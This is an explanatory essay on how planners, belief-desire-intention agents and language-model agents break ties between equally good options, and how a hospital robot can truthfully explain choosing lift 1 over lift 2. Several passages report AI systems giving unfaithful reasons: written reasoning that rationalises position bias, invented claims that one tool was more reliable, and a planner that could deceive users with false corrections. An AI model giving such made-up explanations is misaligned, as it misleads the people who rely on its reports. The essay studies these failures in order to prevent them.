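The preference for low perturbation comes from a study of human explanations. In *How Humans Explain the Difference in the Quality of Plans* (2026), Krarup, Coles and colleagues gave 20 people four planning tasks: making a delivery by truck, taking images with a satellite, building two houses, and collecting samples with a rover. For each task, the participants saw the best plan and then explained why two added constraints made it worse or impossible. They wrote 160 explanations.

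The researchers classified 123 of the explanations as causal and 37 as mere descriptions of what differed. They matched 151 explanations to at least one removal and found 265 removals in total. Of these, 159 (60%) eliminated the whole difference, and about 80% of those left the cost of the original plan unchanged. The researchers had expected people to name a single cause, but only 71 of the 151 explanations did so, which was not significantly different from half.

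People also gave different causes for the same difference. In the delivery task, 16 explanations mentioned the longer drive, 12 mentioned refrigeration and 11 mentioned the meat spoiling. The sample is small, and the significance tests treat answers from the same person as independent, so the percentages are a rough guide. Krarup and colleagues describe the study as exploratory.

The study can't show how people explain ties, because every question stated that the alternative was worse or impossible. But 48 of the 265 removals had no effect on the difference. In the satellite task, for example, many people blamed the time needed to switch on and calibrate a second instrument, although the satellite could do this while doing other things. If people treat ties the same way, they may explain a choice by a visible difference that had no effect on the score.

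Krarup and colleagues also used the findings to speed up the search. They tested three ways of deciding which removal to try next, on problems from planning competitions. The best way was to compare the plans from before and after a removal and count the actions that appear in only one of them. With this guidance, the search found a first adequate explanation in 218 seconds on average, compared with 323 seconds without guidance. Part of the time is spent solving each changed problem, which limits the time that better guidance can save. The experiment excluded ties by design, because the researchers added random constraints to each problem until its plan became worse or impossible.

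### Correcting the user's model

A user may question a plan because her model of the task differs from the planner's. *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) treats an explanation as a set of corrections to the user's model. After the corrections, the plan must be optimal in her model too.

For example, a robot called Fetch must tuck in its arm and lower its body before it drives, or it may fall over. A person who doesn't know this considers tucking the arm unnecessary. Adding one rule to the person's model, that moving requires a tucked arm, is enough to leave it with no better plan than the robot's.

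The program starts from the user's model and applies corrections from the robot's model, trying small sets before larger ones. It stops at the first set that makes the robot's plan optimal. Chakraborti and colleagues call the result a *minimally complete explanation*. They also define a *monotonic* explanation, which stays valid if the user later learns about any of the remaining differences between the models.

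To test the search, they deleted random parts of the robot's model and used the result as the user's model. On a standard block-stacking task with ten differences between the two models, two or three corrections were enough to explain each plan. The search gets slower as the number of differences grows. On one problem, it took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

#### A justified plan among several

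Suppose the nurse believes lift 1 takes ten minutes. In her model, lift 1 costs 12, while lift 2 and the ramp cost 10. The program's explanation would be that lift 1 takes eight minutes. This is useful because she had thought the robot was wasting time. In her corrected model, all three routes cost 10, so she knows the robot made no mistake, but she still doesn't know why it took lift 1 rather than lift 2.

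The method counts this explanation as complete because it requires only that no plan be better than the robot's, so other plans may be equally good. If the nurse's model was correct from the start, lift 1 meets this requirement immediately and the program returns an empty set of corrections.

An empty set can also leave a false belief in place. Suppose the nurse wrongly believes that lift 2 takes ten minutes but is right about everything else. Lift 1 is already one of the best routes in her model, so the program corrects nothing, and she still thinks lift 1 was better than lift 2. A monotonic explanation would also be empty, because lift 1 stays optimal when she learns the true time. To prevent this, the program would have to correct her beliefs about the foil even when the robot's plan doesn't depend on them.

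A stricter test could require the robot's plan to be better than every other plan. The three routes are equally good in the robot's model, so lift 1 could pass that test only while the nurse's model still contained an error. Chakraborti and colleagues allow only corrections that agree with the robot's model. They warn that a planner without this restriction could deceive people, for instance with the false claim that lift 2 is slower.

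More corrections wouldn't supply the missing answer either. The models in this method contain the initial facts, the goals, and the preconditions, effects and costs of actions. They don't contain the order of the planner's list, which is part of the program that searches the model. The nurse can therefore know everything about the lifts and the robot's penalties and still be unable to work out which lift the robot will take.

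Instead of correcting the user, the robot can choose a plan she already expects, and when several plans are equally good, it can do so without accepting a worse one.

### Agents with beliefs, desires and intentions

An explanation program can find the point in a belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent's goal tree where the agent chose one branch over another. Michael Winikoff's *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* builds answers from *desires* (the goals an action serves), *beliefs* (conditions that did or did not hold), and *valuings* (preferences between available options).

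Winikoff's example is an agent that wants coffee. It can get free coffee from the kitchen with a staff card, better coffee from the office of a colleague, Ann, or expensive coffee from a shop. Ann is out, and the agent uses its own card in the kitchen. If someone asks why it got its own card, the full answer has six items, including Ann's absence and a preference for the kitchen over the shop. If the person asks why it didn't borrow another colleague's card, only two items remain, which are that the agent had its own card and that it preferred using it to borrowing one.

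The contrast filters out the goals that both actions serve and the conditions that don't affect the choice between them. For the nurse's question about lift 2, it would correctly remove the goal of reaching the ward.

The method's rule for preferences makes a wrong inference when options tie. Where the agent has a free choice, the rule records every available option the agent didn't take as less preferred. The robot took lift 1 when lift 2 was also available, so the answer would include "lift 1 is preferred to lift 2", even though the robot's objective contains no such preference.

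Designers can avoid the false preference by using the method's *ordered* choice, in which the agent takes the first option whose condition holds. If the tree lists lift 1 before lift 2, the program generates no preference between them. Its answer to the nurse would be that lift 1 was available. This is true, but lift 2 was available too, and the answer omits that the robot took lift 1 because it was listed first. The program mentions earlier options only if the agent passed over the foil to reach the action it took, for example if lift 1 was out of service and the robot went on to lift 2.

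#### Shorter answers and trust

Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees and compared the full and contrastive explanations for their actions. Once the full explanation had more than about ten items, the typical contrastive one stopped growing, so the difference in size increased as the full explanation got longer.

In the second test, also reported in *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, people read about a robot that makes pancakes and a search-and-rescue drone, in three situations each. They received full explanations, contrastive explanations or none. Winikoff analysed 104 responses after excluding people who failed attention checks or gave inconsistent answers about trust.

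| Median trust, on a five-point scale | Full | Contrastive | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancake robot | 3.17 | 3.5 | 3.33 |
| Search-and-rescue drone | 3.0 | 3.67 | 3.5 |

The paper gives the medians for full explanations as 3.0 and 3.17 in one place and as 3.17 and 3.0 in another. The table uses the second version. People trusted both systems significantly more with contrastive explanations than with full ones, but trust with either kind did not differ significantly from trust with no explanation. In two of the six situations, people who received full explanations were less confident that the system had acted correctly than people who received none.

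People preferred the contrastive version in two situations and the full version in two others, with no significant preference in the remaining two. Winikoff suggests that a contrastive explanation may disappoint people if it uses a foil they didn't have in mind. In one situation, the contrastive explanation compared two ways of flipping a pancake but didn't mention that the pancake was ready to flip. He recommends letting users name the foil.

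The study measured trust, confidence, perceived understanding and opinions of the explanations, none of which would reveal a false preference. People might well trust a robot more for saying "I preferred lift 1", because it is short and answers the question directly.

#### Looking for the event that ruled out the foil

Davies and Esfandiari, in *Ex-Plan* (2026), use a log of the agent's beliefs, goals, plan choices and actions. Their example is a household robot that orders beer online, and the user asks why it didn't get one from the fridge. The program works in four steps:

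1. It finds the plan that produced the order.
2. It finds a plan that contains the foil, getting a beer from the fridge. If there are several, it selects the one whose conditions are most similar to those of the actual plan.
3. It lists the conditions that the foil's plan requires and the actual plan doesn't. Here the only one is that the fridge contains beer.
4. It searches the log for the last event that made this condition false before the robot chose its plan. The event is the robot's discovery that the fridge was empty.

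This gives the user the specific moment when the alternative became impossible. Davies and Esfandiari reason that because the agent carried out the actual plan instead of the foil's, some condition of the foil's plan must have failed. That doesn't follow in a tie, because the conditions of both plans can hold.

Suppose taking lift 2 requires it to be free. The log records that lift 2 was busy at 9:00 and free at 9:05, and that the robot chose lift 1 at 9:10. Because the 9:05 event reversed the 9:00 one, the program finds no event that ruled out lift 2 and returns nothing for that condition. If the two plans had identical conditions, the program would have nothing to search for.

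An empty result is better than an invented preference, but it doesn't prove that the foil stayed possible. If the robot never had information about lift 2, the log would contain no event that made "lift 2 is free" false, and the search would also return nothing. To tell these cases apart, the program should check whether every condition of the foil's plan held at the moment of choice. If they all did, the robot can truthfully tell the nurse that lift 2 was available. It still needs the two scores to tell her whether lift 2 was equally good.

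### What would have had to change?

Another kind of explanation describes the smallest change that would have led to the foil. Kurtz, Birbil and den Hertog distinguish two versions for optimisation problems. After a *weak* counterfactual change, the foil holds in at least one optimal solution, and after a *strong* one it holds in all of them.

The difference matters most when the options are equally good. The table shows how much faster each of the robot's other routes would have to be if its energy use stayed the same.

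| Foil | Weak: the foil is among the best routes | Strong: every best route uses the foil |
|---|---|---|
| Lift 2 | No change | Any reduction at all |
| Ramp | No change | Any reduction at all |
| Service corridor | 0.2 minutes | More than 0.2 minutes |
| Outdoor path | 4 minutes | More than 4 minutes |

For lift 2, the weak answer is that nothing would have had to change. This is true because the route using lift 2 was already one of the best, and the nurse can learn from it that there is a tie. But it doesn't mean that the robot would have taken lift 2. If the robot repeats the delivery with the list in the same order, it will take lift 1 again.

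A strong change guarantees that a robot which maximises its score takes lift 2. There is no smallest strong change, because half of any reduction in lift 2's time would also be enough, so a program needs a minimum step, such as one second. The robot would then tell the nurse that it would have taken lift 2 if lift 2 had been one second faster. This is true, but it suggests that lift 2 was a second slower than lift 1, and it would also be true if lift 2 had been half a second slower. The robot should give the strong answer only if it also says that the two lifts are now equal.

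Whether a strong counterfactual exists also depends on which changes the program may make. If it may change only the penalties for time and energy, it can make the ramp the single best route, for instance by raising the time penalty slightly. But it can't make one lift better than the other, so lift 2 has no strong counterfactual under this restriction. The program would have to change something specific to one lift, such as its travel time.

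Neither version covers the simplest change, moving lift 2 to the top of the list. That would change the robot's choice without changing the optimisation problem.

### Is it enough to show that the alternative was no better?

Several of these methods stop once they have shown that the foil is no better. Borgo and colleagues (2018) defend this standard for planners whose users suggest an alternative action. The planner can justify its choice by showing that the suggestion leads to a plan that is no better. Chakraborti and colleagues similarly hold that an optimal plan needs no further explanation for someone who shares the planner's model and can reason as well as it does.

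The standard suits a user who suspects a mistake. If the nurse wants to know whether the robot could have delivered the medicine sooner without using more energy, proof that no route scores higher answers the question. In a tie, the robot can't give a stronger justification, and if it had to prove lift 1 better before using it, it could never start the delivery.

Saying that lift 2 was no better doesn't explain why the robot chose lift 1 over lift 2, because the same reason would fit either choice equally well. If the robot had taken lift 2, it could have said that lift 1 was no better.

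The wording also doesn't show how good the foil was. "No better" is true both of lift 2, which scores the same as lift 1, and of the outdoor path, which scores 4 points less. A nurse who hears it about lift 2 may conclude that lift 2 is worse and tell her colleagues to keep the robot away from it. If lift 1 later breaks down, she may expect a delay that won't happen. "Exactly as good" takes no longer to say, and the planner already has the two scores it needs to make that comparison.

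Even calling the ramp "exactly as good" would leave out the trade-off between time and energy. A proof that the ramp is no better under the robot's objective also can't show the nurse whether the hospital has set the right penalties.

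## Finding out what selected the action

The two lifts have the same score and the same outcome, so something outside the objective selected lift 1. It could be the order of a list, a random draw, the way the planner searches, a rounding error or a tendency learned in training. The designers can look for the cause in the code, and they can change one thing at a time to see whether the robot's choice changes.

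### Common tie-breakers

The simplest program goes through the list of routes and keeps the best one so far. If it replaces that route only when a new one scores higher (>), it chooses the first of the tied routes, lift 1. If it also replaces it when the scores are equal (≥), it chooses the last, the ramp. The list may be sorted alphabetically or left in the order someone typed it. Some data structures keep no fixed order, so the order can change when the program restarts.

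Other programs pick one of the tied routes at random. A random number generator calculates its numbers from a starting value, called the *seed*, so the same seed always gives the same numbers. If the robot restarts every morning with the same seed, it takes the same lift on its first trip every day, which staff could easily mistake for a preference.

#### The planner's search order

Many planners use A\*, a standard method for finding a lowest-cost path. It keeps a queue of states it has reached and continues from the one with the lowest f = g + h, where g is the cost so far and h is an estimate of the remaining cost. Several states often share the lowest f. *Tie-Breaking Strategies for Cost-Optimal Best First Search* (Asai and Fukunaga, 2017) traces how programmers have handled these ties. As published in 1968, A\* resolved ties arbitrarily, except in favour of a goal. Planners now usually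 prefer the smaller h and settle remaining ties by taking the oldest state in the queue (first in, first out, or FIFO), the newest (last in, first out, or LIFO) or a random one.

Suppose the robot's planner generates the routes in the order lift 1, lift 2, ramp. Both lifts lead to the same state. When A\* reaches a state for the second time at the same cost, it normally keeps the earlier path, so it discards lift 2. The ramp leads to a different state, so two states remain, both with f = 10 and h = 0. FIFO returns lift 1 and LIFO returns the ramp. Neither can return lift 2 unless the planner generates it before lift 1.

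Programmers usually choose these rules for speed. With one method of estimating h, Asai and Fukunaga's planner solved 443 of 1,104 competition problems within five minutes when it broke ties by FIFO alone, and 558 when it used LIFO alone. Fast Downward, a widely used planner, applied FIFO after comparing h. Another library used LIFO without documenting it, apparently because LIFO was easy to implement. The designers of a robot that uses such a planner may not know that the planner has a tie-breaking rule.

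*Expansion Counts under Standard A\* Tie-Breaking Strategies on the Final Plateau* (Fukunaga, 2026) gives an example on a grid where the planner always tries directions in the order up, right, down, left. A corridor to the goal and a dead end look equally promising from the start. FIFO enters the corridor and finishes after examining 10 states, while LIFO enters the dead end first and examines 27. Flipping the grid along its diagonal reverses the results. Both rules return the same plan because there is only one best path. If both branches had led to the goal at the same cost, the rules would have returned different plans. The designers need to know both the queue rule and the order of the directions to predict which plan each rule would return.

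#### Rounding errors and habits

Computers store most decimal fractions inexactly. In double-precision arithmetic, adding 0.1 a hundred times gives about 9.99999999999998 instead of 10. If the program calculates lift 1's total as 8 + 2 but adds up lift 2's total in a hundred steps of 0.1, lift 2's total comes out slightly lower, so the planner takes lift 2 even though lift 1 comes first in the list. On processors that perform many additions at once, the order of the additions can vary between runs, so the robot's choice can vary too.

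A learning robot may have applied its tie-breaker long ago. Suppose every route starts with a stored value of zero and the learning step is a tenth, as in the earlier example. On its first trip, the robot takes lift 1 because lift 1 is first in the list. The trip scores 10, so lift 1's value rises to 1 while the other routes stay at zero. If the robot never explores, it will take lift 1 on every later trip. The list order broke the tie only on the first trip, so shuffling the list now would make no difference.

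### Changing one thing at a time

The robot should record the following at every decision:

- the tied routes and their unrounded scores
- the order in which the program considered them
- the tie-breaking rule
- the random seed
- the software version.

With this log, the designers can replay the trip the nurse asked about. If the replay doesn't reproduce the choice, the log is missing something that affected it. If it does, they can swap the two lifts in the list and change nothing else. If the robot now takes lift 2, the choice on that trip depended on the order of the list.

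Suppose instead that the code is a commercial secret and there is no log. The designers close the ramp, so that only the two lifts tie, and run the same delivery 20 times. Lift 1 is listed first in ten runs and lift 2 in the other ten. The robot takes the first-listed lift every time. A fair draw would do this with probability (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. The result can't be due to one lift being better than the other, because the robot takes each lift ten times.

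A weaker pattern would be less convincing. In about 2% of experiments with 20 choices, a fair draw would pick the first-listed lift at least 15 times, and designers who look for several patterns will sometimes find one by chance.

The one-in-a-million figure also assumes 20 independent draws. If the program resets its seed to the same value before each run, the generator returns the same number every time, and the robot may pick the lift at the same position in the list in all 20 runs. There would then be an even chance of seeing it pick the first-listed lift every time, although the program draws at random. The designers should use a new seed for each run.

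The table shows what to expect from three tie-breakers, if new seeds are used throughout.

| Change | First in the list | Random draw | Learned habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle the list | Same position, so the lift changes | No pattern | Same lift in any position |
| Swap the lifts' names | No effect, unless the program sorts by name | No pattern | The habit may follow the name to the other lift |
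| Change only the seed | Same lift | The lift varies | Same lift |
| Retrain with a new seed and list order | Same position | No pattern | The habit may switch to the other lift |

Rounding errors need a separate test because their effect can look like a habit. The designers can round the scores to six decimal places before the program compares them. If the robot then switches to the first lift in the list, a rounding error determined its earlier choice.

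These tests show what the choice depends on, but not always the mechanism. For example, a program that keeps the first maximum and a planner that uses a FIFO queue could both take the first-listed lift in all 20 runs.

### Why feature attributions don't settle the matter

Many explanation programs for neural networks report *feature attributions*, scores for how much each input contributed to the output. A *saliency map*, for example, measures how much a slight change in each input would change the output. For the robot's choice, it might rank the destination first and the battery charge second, but these inputs support both lifts equally. The list order and the random seed usually aren't inputs to the network, so an attribution can't show whether either one decided the choice.

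Attributions can also differ between networks that always choose the same actions. This is called the *Rashomon effect*, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, demonstrated it with a simulated taxi that must complete five jobs without running out of fuel. They used a model checker, a program that verifies properties of a formal model, to calculate an optimal policy. They then trained 100 neural networks to imitate it, using the same data but a different random seed for each.

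Gross and colleagues calculated every state each network could reach and the probability of every transition, then compared the results. A few test drives couldn't prove that two networks behave identically, because new passengers appear at random places. They found ten groups of identically behaving networks. The largest contained 82 networks, each guaranteed to complete the five jobs.

They then ranked the ten input features by importance for each of the 82 networks. The paper lists 21 networks that share their ranking with at least one other, and these still have nine different rankings among them. Fuel comes second in some and third in others, and the taxi's horizontal position ranges from second to fourth. A flag called "done" comes first in all of them, and it apparently records whether the run has ended. If so, it has the same value whenever the taxi still has a decision to make, so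 it can't explain why the taxi chose different actions in different places.

Gross and colleagues distinguish this effect from having several optimal policies, which typically take different actions or visit different states. Their 82 networks take the same actions, so the experiment isn't about ties. It does show that an attribution describes how one network works internally, and that another can produce the same behaviour differently. If two hospital robots always took lift 1, one attribution might give more weight to the battery and the other to the robot's location, and neither would show why the robots didn't take lift 2.

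The experiment also suggests that designers may need to look for a tie-breaker in the program that produced the training examples. There may be many ways to complete five taxi jobs, but the model checker supplied only one policy for the networks to copy. If that policy chose between equally good actions, the networks would have learned the choice without any record of the alternatives.

The internal differences can still matter when the task changes. When Gross and colleagues increased the number of jobs from five to seven, five of the networks that had behaved identically had probabilities of completing all the jobs that ranged from 0 to 1. Designers should therefore repeat tests when a robot's task changes.

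### Language-model agents and equivalent tools

A language-model agent uses a large language model to decide what to do, often by choosing from a list of software tools. Its code may contain no tie-breaking rule, because the model chooses a tool by generating its name. Researchers can still test what affects the choice by shuffling the list, changing the tools' names and descriptions, or training the model further.

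#### The effect of position

Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *BiasBusters*, tested seven models on ten groups of five interchangeable tools, such as weather services. They ran each request five times and rotated the list so that every tool came first once. To measure bias, they compared the models' choices with an even split:

δ = ½ Σ |Pᵢ − 1/K|.

K is the number of tools, and Pᵢ is the share of choices that went to tool i, or to position i in the list. With five tools, δ is 0 for an even split and 0.8 if the model always makes the same choice. DeepSeek-V3.2 had a δ of 0.50 for position and 0.25 for tool. The largest Qwen3 model depended less on position (0.17) and more on the tool (0.33). Position generally mattered more when the model had no clear favourite tool.

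Newer models show strong position effects too. *Which Metadata Matters for LLM Tool Selection in MCP?* (Li, Qiao and Gao, 2026) tested five models in August and September 2026. When two tools for placing an order differed only in their names, each model chose the first-listed tool in 92% to 100% of trials.

The direction of the effect can depend on the experiment. In *Advertising to Agents*, Wang (2026) gave two small OpenAI models pairs of identical listings, and they chose the first about 86% of the time. In an exploratory test with neutral listings, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose the first only 21% of the time. But in Li and colleagues' ordering task, the same model always chose the first when only the names or descriptions differed. Designers therefore need to test an agent with the prompt and list format it will use in practice.

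Page layout has a similar effect on shopping agents. In *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) showed three models eight products in two rows of four, and randomly varied the positions, prices and ratings. All three models favoured the top row, but not the same columns. For Claude Sonnet 4, moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row raised its estimated chance of being chosen about fivefold, from 4.5%. Telling the agents to ignore position made little difference.

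When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top. Blankenstein and colleagues also had to repeat their DeepSeek runs because the provider had updated the model without notice. A log should therefore include the model version and the date of each choice.

*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) reports that most language-model agents showed little position bias when they chose independently from randomly ordered lists, and that humans showed more.

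#### The effect of wording

Tools from different providers usually differ in wording as well as position. To separate the two, Li and colleagues use a conditional logit model, which gives the probability of choosing the tool in position i as

P(i) = exp(βxᵢ + γᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(βxⱼ + γⱼ).

Here xᵢ is 1 if the tool in position i has the wording under test and 0 otherwise, β is the effect of that wording, and γᵢ is the effect of position i compared with the last position. Suppose there are two tools and γ₁ is 3. If both tools have the same wording, the model chooses the first about 95% of the time. If only the second has the wording under test and β is 3, the two effects cancel out and the model chooses each tool 50% of the time.

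When a model chooses the first tool in every trial, the effect of position could be hiding an effect of wording. Likewise, if the robot always takes the first lift in the list, the shuffling test can't reveal a weaker habit that would determine its choice if the designers removed the list order.

Small changes in a tool's wording can have a large effect on how often models choose it. When Li and colleagues renamed an email tool's "to" field "recipient_id", the five models chose that tool in 1% to 10% of trials. With "receiver" instead, the models chose it in 35% to 51%. Li and colleagues suggest that "recipient_id" implies an identifier instead of an email address. Adding the same explanation of the field to both tools removed the drop. In Wang's main experiment, adding four kinds of praise, such as "world-class", raised a tool's share by about 43 percentage points.

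*Source Preference in the Wild* (2026) applies another form of the renaming test to agents that search the web. It swaps the sources' names but keeps their content fixed, so any change in the agent's choice must come from the names.

A tie-breaker should matter only when the options are equally good, and position often behaved this way. When a request included someone to copy in and only one email tool could do so, all five of Li and colleagues' models chose that tool, even when it came second. But praise sometimes outweighed a real difference between tools. The smaller of Wang's two models chose a tool whose numerical limit was too low for the task in 16% of trials without praise, and in 51% when that tool was praised. Those choices were mistakes, so an explanation that called the tools equally good would be false.

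#### The effect of training

Blankenstein and colleagues also tested whether training can create a preference. They further trained a small Qwen3 model on text full of material about one language-identification tool, about 3.5 million tokens (short pieces of text) in total. The model chose this tool 0.6% of the time before the extra training, 12.2% after a third of it, and 12.8% by the end. Exposure in training can therefore explain part of a preference, but the model still chose other tools in most trials.

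### Do the stated reasons name the cause?

A language-model agent can also be asked why it chose a tool, and it will usually give a fluent answer. Little direct evidence shows whether such answers mention position or wording. Blankenstein and colleagues had each model write out brief reasoning before it chose. A preliminary look suggested that the models often gave no explicit reason for their particular choice, but the researchers left a systematic analysis for later work.

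Allouah and colleagues prompted the agent to explain what made the chosen product "superior". If the products were identical, this prompt would invite a false answer, because none of them would be superior. Their main analysis measures what the agents chose and doesn't compare the explanations with the measured effects of position.

Asking a model to reason before it chooses doesn't reliably remove position bias. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) tested this with four small models. The estimated bias rose from 0.17 to 2.63 for Llama 3.1 and went from 0.31 to −1.14 for Qwen 3, a stronger bias in the opposite direction. It also became stronger in the other two models. The paper suggests that the written reasoning may rationalise the bias instead of correcting it.

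*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) tested language models that judge pairs of texts. The judges compared two summaries written by the same model, one labelled as a language model's work and the other as a traditional system's. Depending on the judge, the labels moved between 29% and 51% of the probability towards the choice they favoured. This shows that labels can influence a choice, but not how often the judges' explanations conceal that influence.

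Designers could test explanations by giving an agent two identical tools, shuffling them, and asking for a reason each time. If the agent picks the first tool in all 20 runs and each time reports that it was more reliable, the reason is false, because the tools are equally reliable.

#### The stockings study

*Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a similar test on people, in which 52 shoppers judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. Shoppers chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. They explained their choices by qualities such as the knit or the workmanship, and none of them mentioned position. When the researchers asked whether position could have had an effect, nearly all the shoppers denied it.

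Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often don't know what caused their choices and instead give a reason that seems plausible. Newell and Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, dispute this reading of the study. They suggest that shoppers examined the pairs from left to right and preferred the current pair if it was no worse than the one before. On this account, the shoppers were comparing quality, and position mattered only because it determined the order in which they saw the stockings. They could then be right to say they had judged by quality and to deny they had chosen by position.

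This is the rule a program follows when it replaces its remembered option with a new one that scores at least as high. Even if Newell and Shanks are right, quality doesn't explain why a shopper chose the fourth pair rather than the third, because the two were equally good. The shopper chose the fourth pair because they looked at it last. Researchers could test this by asking some shoppers to start from the right. If those shoppers mostly chose the pair on the far left, the order of inspection would explain the result better than a preference for the right-hand side.

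## Answering when nothing favoured the chosen action

Once the designers know what selected lift 1, the robot can report it. Whether the report explains why the robot took lift 1 rather than lift 2 depends on the tie-breaker. If the robot used a fixed list, it took lift 1 because lift 1 came before lift 2 on the list. If it used a random draw, there may be no such difference between the lifts to report, and philosophers disagree about whether anyone can explain the result.

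### Explaining a random draw

Suppose the ramp is closed, and the robot uses a physical random device to choose between two lifts with equal probability. The device selects lift 1.

Lewis holds that we can explain why the robot took lift 1, but not why it took lift 1 rather than lift 2. The robot took lift 1 because the ward ordered medicine, the two lifts tied for the best score, and the device selected lift 1. To explain why it took lift 1 rather than lift 2, we would have to say how these causes differ from those a ride in lift 2 would have had. They don't differ, because the same order, scores and device could have led to lift 2. Lewis thinks this holds whatever the probabilities, even if the device selected lift 1 nine times out of ten.

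In *Contrastive Explanation and the Demons of Determinism*, Hitchcock (1999) calls this position an untenable compromise. He argues that if we can explain chance events at all, we can also explain them contrastively. For him, a fact is relevant to the question "why A rather than B?" if it changes the probability of A, given that one of the two happened. Suppose the nurse knows that the device strongly favours one lift, but not which, so she gives each an even chance. Learning that the device selects lift 1 nine times out of ten raises her probability for lift 1 to 90%, so this fact is relevant to why it chose lift 1 rather than the other.

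Elliott Sober, in *Contrastive Causal Explanation and the Explanatoriness of Deterministic and Probabilistic Hypotheses Theories*, objects that something can be relevant in this sense without explaining the contrast. Suppose the designers were equally likely to install a fair device or one that selects lift 1 only 10% of the time. Before we know which they installed, the probability of lift 1 is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.3. Learning that the device is fair raises it to 0.5, so the fairness is relevant. But a fair device doesn't favour either lift, so it can't explain why the robot took lift 1 rather than lift 2. Sober therefore requires the cause to make the fact more probable than the foil.

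The table shows whether the selection rule explains why the robot took lift 1 rather than lift 2.

| Probability that the rule selects lift 1 | According to Lewis | According to Sober |
|---|---|---|
| 100% (first in a fixed list) | Yes | Yes |
| 90% | No | Yes |
| 50% | No | No |
| 10% | No | No |

The two philosophers disagree only about the second row. Both conclude that a rule to draw fairly between tied routes, which most designers would program, explains nothing about why the agent took one route rather than another.

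The same rule can still explain other contrasts. Sober's example is an urn in which 20% of the balls are green and the rest are red. The mixture explains why someone drew a green ball rather than a purple one, but not why they drew a green ball rather than a red one. If the ramp is open and the robot draws among all three tied routes, each has a probability of one third and the outdoor path has a probability of zero. The rule then explains why the robot took lift 1 rather than the outdoor path, but not why it took lift 1 rather than lift 2 or the ramp.

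Most software has no chance device, and its seed determines every draw. Suppose the program sends the robot to lift 1 when the number is below 0.5, and the generator returns 0.31. Citing 0.31 meets Lipton's difference condition, because a number in lift 1's range helped cause the ride and no number fell in lift 2's range. A robot with a chance device could also cite 0.31, but if the nurse then asked why the number was 0.31 rather than 0.81, Lewis's argument would apply.

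Telling the nurse that the robot picked a lift at random would help her more than either number, neither of which would help much. Lewis favours the philosopher Peter Railton's model, which explains a chance event by giving the laws and circumstances that determined its probability and then stating that it happened. Following this model, the robot could briefly tell the nurse that its planner gave each lift an equal chance and lift 1 came up. *The Explanation of Chance Events* argues that even a chance event with a substantial explanation can, in one sense, happen for no reason. The robot can therefore explain how the draw works and still admit that there was no reason for its result.

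### Picking and choosing

The philosopher Edna Ullmann-Margalit distinguishes *choosing*, which is deciding for reasons, from *picking*, which is selecting when strictly indifferent between the alternatives. A shopper facing a row of soup cans picks one. She has a reason to take a can, because she wants soup, but no reason to take this can rather than the one beside it.

The robot is in the same position with the two lifts. Many bad explanations of ties present a reason for taking any one of the optimal routes as if it were a reason for taking the chosen one.

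In their work on the distinction in the 1970s, Ullmann-Margalit and the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser also consider cases where the options aren't interchangeable. Someone who has to open one of several doors without knowing what is behind them can rationally pick one at random, even though the outcomes may differ greatly. Someone booking a hotel may reasonably pick one without comparing the candidates in detail, to save effort.

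A robot that has made only a few trips by each route is like the person facing the doors. One route may be much better, but the robot has too little data to tell which. The hotel is closer to a near-tie, where the robot could work out whether lift 1 or the service corridor is better, but the difference isn't worth the computation. A truthful explanation should distinguish between these cases, because the nurse might respond differently to "the routes are equally good", "the robot doesn't know which is better" and "the robot didn't check".

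The robot's objective does not favour the lift over the ramp, so the robot picks one without a reason. The nurse may have a reason to prefer one route that the objective leaves out, such as a patient in pain, in which case she would be choosing rather than picking. The robot would be wrong to tell her that there was no reason to prefer either route. It can truthfully say only that its objective contained none.

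### What the robot can truthfully tell the nurse

The robot can give several kinds of answer, each true only under certain conditions. In the table, B is the route the nurse asks about.

| Kind of answer | When it is true |
|---|---|
| Lift 1 was not better than B | B has the same score as lift 1 |
| Even if the robot had taken B, the result would have been the same | The two routes have identical effects, and those effects are certain |
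| B has an advantage and a disadvantage that cancel out | The routes have equal value but different outcomes |
| A particular rule selected lift 1 | That rule is what separated lift 1 from B |
| You can choose B instead | The robot will follow the instruction |

The answer should usually start by saying that nothing favoured the chosen action, because someone who asks "why lift 1 rather than lift 2?" often assumes that lift 1 was better. Lewis counts failing to correct a questioner's false belief about the causes as a fault in an explanation. He imagines someone who thinks a good explanation of any current event must reveal a CIA plot. If the CIA had nothing to do with the event, Lewis says we should tell him so, and that telling him what he hopes to hear has no merit at all.

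Lewis also counts negative information as explanatory. If someone asks why a CIA man was present when a head of state dropped dead, they learn from the answer "just coincidence" that no plot was among the recent causes. Similarly, a nurse may suspect that the robot avoids lift 2 because the lift is faulty. If she is told that the lifts scored the same, she learns that no fault affected the decision, even before she hears about the list.

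The robot should give both the correction and the tie-breaker. If it tells her only that lift 1 is first on its list, she may assume that the list ranks the routes from best to worst.

Lewis's list of faults also includes giving correct information without good grounds for believing it. The robot should name a tie-breaker only if the code or the records identify it. If they don't, it can answer: "Lift 1 and lift 2 were equally good. The records don't show how the planner chose between them." This answer is less satisfying than a made-up reason, but it is true and corrects the nurse's assumption.

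#### Lift 1 against lift 2

Suppose the planner takes the first of the tied routes on its list. The full answer could be:

"Lift 1 and lift 2 were equally good. Each ride should take eight minutes and use two units of energy. When routes score the same, the planner takes the first one on its list, and lift 1 comes before lift 2. You can choose lift 2 for the next delivery."

The second sentence lists what the robot compared, so the nurse can see that it didn't consider whether porters need lift 2. If the tie-breaker was a random draw, the third sentence should instead read "The planner picked one of the tied routes at random, with equal chances."

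#### Lift 1 against the ramp

"The ramp scored the same as lift 1. It would have been two minutes faster but would have used two more units of energy, and the robot's settings give a minute and a unit of energy equal weight. When routes tie, the planner takes the one listed first, and lift 1 is listed before the ramp. If this delivery is urgent, you can choose the ramp."

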